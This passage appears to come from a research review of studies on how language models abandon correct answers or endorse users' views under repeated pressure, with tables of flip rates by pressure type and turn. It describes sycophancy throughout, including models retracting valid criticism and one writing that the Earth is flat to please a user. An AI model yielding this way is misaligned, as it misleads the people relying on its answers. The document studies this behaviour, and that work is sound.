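When a model held the user's position at the end of the conversation, it had first adopted it after the first push in 84.0% of cases, after the second in 9.3% and after the third in 6.6%. These figures combine questions on which the models behaved very differently. They endorsed 77.0% of the personal choices that users pushed, but gave way on only 1.3% of established facts. On personal choices, at least 92% of each model's adoptions began at the first push, so later pushes must have produced a somewhat larger share of adoptions on the remaining questions than the overall figures suggest.

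### The same message for ten turns

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing pure repetition in conversation. They took 216 medical questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and sent it the same message in each of ten rounds. Most versions of the message only told the model that it was wrong. One version named a wrong answer, and they ran it with each of the four wrong options.

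| Repeated message | Answer changed at least once | Average round of first change | Wrong after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | 22.7% | 4.6 | 13.4% |
| From a physician | 9.7% | 6.0 | 6.9% |
| From a senior physician | 8.3% | 4.5 | 6.0% |
| Other physicians agree | 15.7% | 5.2 | 13.9% |
| Names a wrong answer | 16.0% | 4.6 | 15.9% |

Bare disagreement changed the most answers even though it named no alternative, so those changes can't be explained by the model copying the user's answer. About four in ten of them had reversed by the end, whereas nearly all the changes to a named answer lasted. This may be because a user who only disagrees tells the model it is wrong again after it switches, which also counts against the new answer. A user who names an answer stops disagreeing once the model adopts it.

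The average timing of the first change doesn't show that each repeat made the next one more effective. Zhu and colleagues conclude that continued pressure gradually weakens a correct decision, because the first changes came late. But the average first change would also come shortly after round 5 if GPT-4o had the same small chance of changing its answer in every round. In a separate test, a single message in which one physician named a wrong answer changed 1.4% of correct answers. Ten independent chances of that size would change 13%, close to the 16.0% in the table. This is only a rough check, because the wording differed between the two tests.

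*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, applied ten turns of pressure to nine models that were grading borderline content, such as possibly toxic posts. The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten. On the five-point scale, a verdict counted as different only if it moved by at least two points.

| Pressure | Two options, turn 1 → 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 → 10 |
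|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 → 26.7 | 0.5 → 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 → 24.0 | 5.8 → 10.0 |
| Claimed expertise | 21.5 → 26.0 | 6.2 → 12.7 |
| Invented consensus of reviewers | 32.3 → 43.5 | 22.0 → 39.6 |
| Another model adapting its arguments | 30.5 → 54.5 | 10.2 → 44.5 |

Simply repeating the task or making trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model, so chance alone probably doesn't explain these results. According to the paper, the three milder kinds of pressure had almost no further effect after turn 2, and the effect of the invented consensus levelled off around turn 4. The adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts through turn 10. This resembles the way varied examples keep adding to an effect after copies of a message have stopped adding much. Some late changes on the five-point scale may have begun early, since a verdict counts as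 changed only once it has moved two points.

None of these experiments compares repeating a sentence within one prompt to repeating it the same number of times across several turns. The early levelling off looks similar in both settings, but in conversation the model also has to produce a new answer at every turn.

### Falling confidence before a change

A model may shift towards the asserted answer over several turns before its printed answer changes. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used yes-or-no questions to look for this shift in six models. They reused the four strategies from the flat-Earth study and again asked the unrecorded question after each turn. In some runs they also varied the source, the wording or the model's instructions, for example by presenting the user as a supervisor or adding statistics.

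On general-knowledge questions, persuasion misled GPT-4o-mini in 16.0% of cases and Llama 3.2-3B in 95.7%. In the Llama model, 82.5% of the changes came at the first persuasive turn. The reported scores average over all four strategies, so they don't show the effect of repetition alone.

The published "average turn" of change is also hard to interpret because it mixes how late a model changes its answer with how often it does. It reaches 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions, although the last possible change was at the final check, numbered 5. So the average must include unchanged answers, which Huang and colleagues coded as 6.

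When the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5, the average started at 4.2. It fell round by round in conversations where the model eventually changed its answer and stayed high where the model kept it. This fits a logit gap that narrows over several messages before it crosses zero. But asking for confidence ratings reduced resistance on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, so the falling ratings may partly reflect a process that the request sped up.

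Stated opinions can also change before behaviour does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another about moral dilemmas and safety questions. With factual arguments, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions over ten rounds, but only 43.3% of the choices it made in related tasks. The stated positions changed early, while the changes in behaviour kept growing. The persuader could vary its arguments, so repetition alone may not have caused the growing change in behaviour.

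### Disagreement without a user

Language models can abandon many of their correct answers when shown a counterargument, even if no user insists on it or expresses displeasure. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,052 questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU. After a correct answer, the prompt stated that some reasoning supported another option, presented the reasoning and asked again. The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers.

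The arguments had one, three, five or ten sentences. Averaged over the models, the flip rate was 48.4% with one sentence and 50.2% with ten, so adding more text in favour of the same wrong option made little difference. However, the rate rose by about 10 points for the two smaller Qwen models.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave a model the same opposing answer either as a user's follow-up or side by side with the model's own answer for comparison. Models accepted it more often as a follow-up. They also yielded more readily to casual remarks than to formally worded critiques, even when the remarks offered little justification. Deference to the user can explain both results. The first may also reflect message order, because a follow-up is the latest message and Kawada and Kellis found that later messages have more influence.

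A user's insistence can change a model's answer even if the user doesn't repeat a claim. In an example from *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, Claude Fable 5.1 twice criticised a message that a user planned to send to a family group chat. The user then demanded a yes or no without giving any new reasons, and the model approved the message and retracted its criticism.

### Agreement when the model is certain

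Training can make a model agree with a user even when it is certain of its answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues tried to isolate this effect in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026). They sampled the model's answer to each question 50 or 100 times and classed the model as certain if all the samples matched. They then had a user suggest a new wrong option once.

On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the suggested answer in 5.5% of cases when certain and 21.9% when uncertain, compared with 7.0% and 77.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Guo and colleagues call the switches under certainty pure sycophancy, but their design can't establish this because a certain model might also copy the suggested option or treat it as evidence. The difference between the two rates is stronger evidence that uncertainty makes models more likely to yield.

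Yang and colleagues found a similar result with logic puzzles whose wrong answers took four or more clues to refute. Models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. When a model can't find the answer itself, following a confident user may be a reasonable guess. That failure is different from abandoning a known answer, but an ordinary flip rate can count both together.

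Changing the instructions while keeping the user's messages fixed gives more direct evidence of deference. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, assigning GPT-4o-mini low self-esteem lowered its resistance to persuasion by 19.2 points on average. On questions chosen because persuasion had previously worked, an instruction to maintain correct answers raised its resistance from 60.1% to 95.0%, so the model could still give most of the right answers. The same instruction raised Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance only from 39.2% to 41.8%.

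### The model's own earlier words

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models followed a false sentence less often after first giving their own answer, which suggests that an earlier answer can help a model resist a false claim. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) makes a related comparison in models that also process images, sending the same pressure message either with the question or after the model has answered and explained its reasoning. The model's rebuttals may also help it resist. Xu and colleagues found that, among the answers Llama-2-7B kept through four turns of persuasion, its confidence had risen on some and fallen on others. By then, the context contained several replies by the model as well as several copies of the claim.

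Attributing an opposing argument to the model itself can also weaken its answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues told each of seven models that it had written the argument in an earlier session. This raised the flip rate in all seven, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 in Qwen3.5-4B. The argument was the same in both versions, so the increase came from the label.

Models sometimes take back a concession they actually made. Yang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user's mood changed and the model had given way at the first or second push. By the last turn, GPT-5.6 Luna had withdrawn its agreement in 56.5% of these conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 55.9%. An experimenter could measure how much a concession affects the model's later answers by replacing it with a neutral reply and continuing the same conversation. Gumaan similarly replaced error messages to separate copying from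 the effect of the error.

### Reasoning before each reply

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models with eight different messages in random order. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer at least once on 33 of the 578 questions it had first answered correctly, while Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. In about half of those cases, Claude switched to a wrong answer once and then returned to the correct one. Across the models, suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges. Each message appeared only once, so the experiment measures resistance to varied pressure rather than to repetition.

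Yang and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning. With reasoning at its maximum, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a wrong answer in any of 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. Some of Claude's longest attempts ran out of space before producing a reply, so its results leave out many of the hardest problems. On the difficult puzzles that received replies both with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered the rate of adopting wrong answers by 7.8 points for Claude and 12.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

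Reasoning helped less on questions with no checkable answer. With reasoning, Claude's endorsement of personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 91.0% to 89.6%. Social pressure can also change what a reasoning model writes about a plain fact. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resists the claim that the Earth is flat until the user makes it a matter of personal trust, and then writes that the Earth is flat. An unrecorded question about the Earth's shape, like those in the flat-Earth study, would help show whether the model's answer had changed or it had agreed only to please the user.
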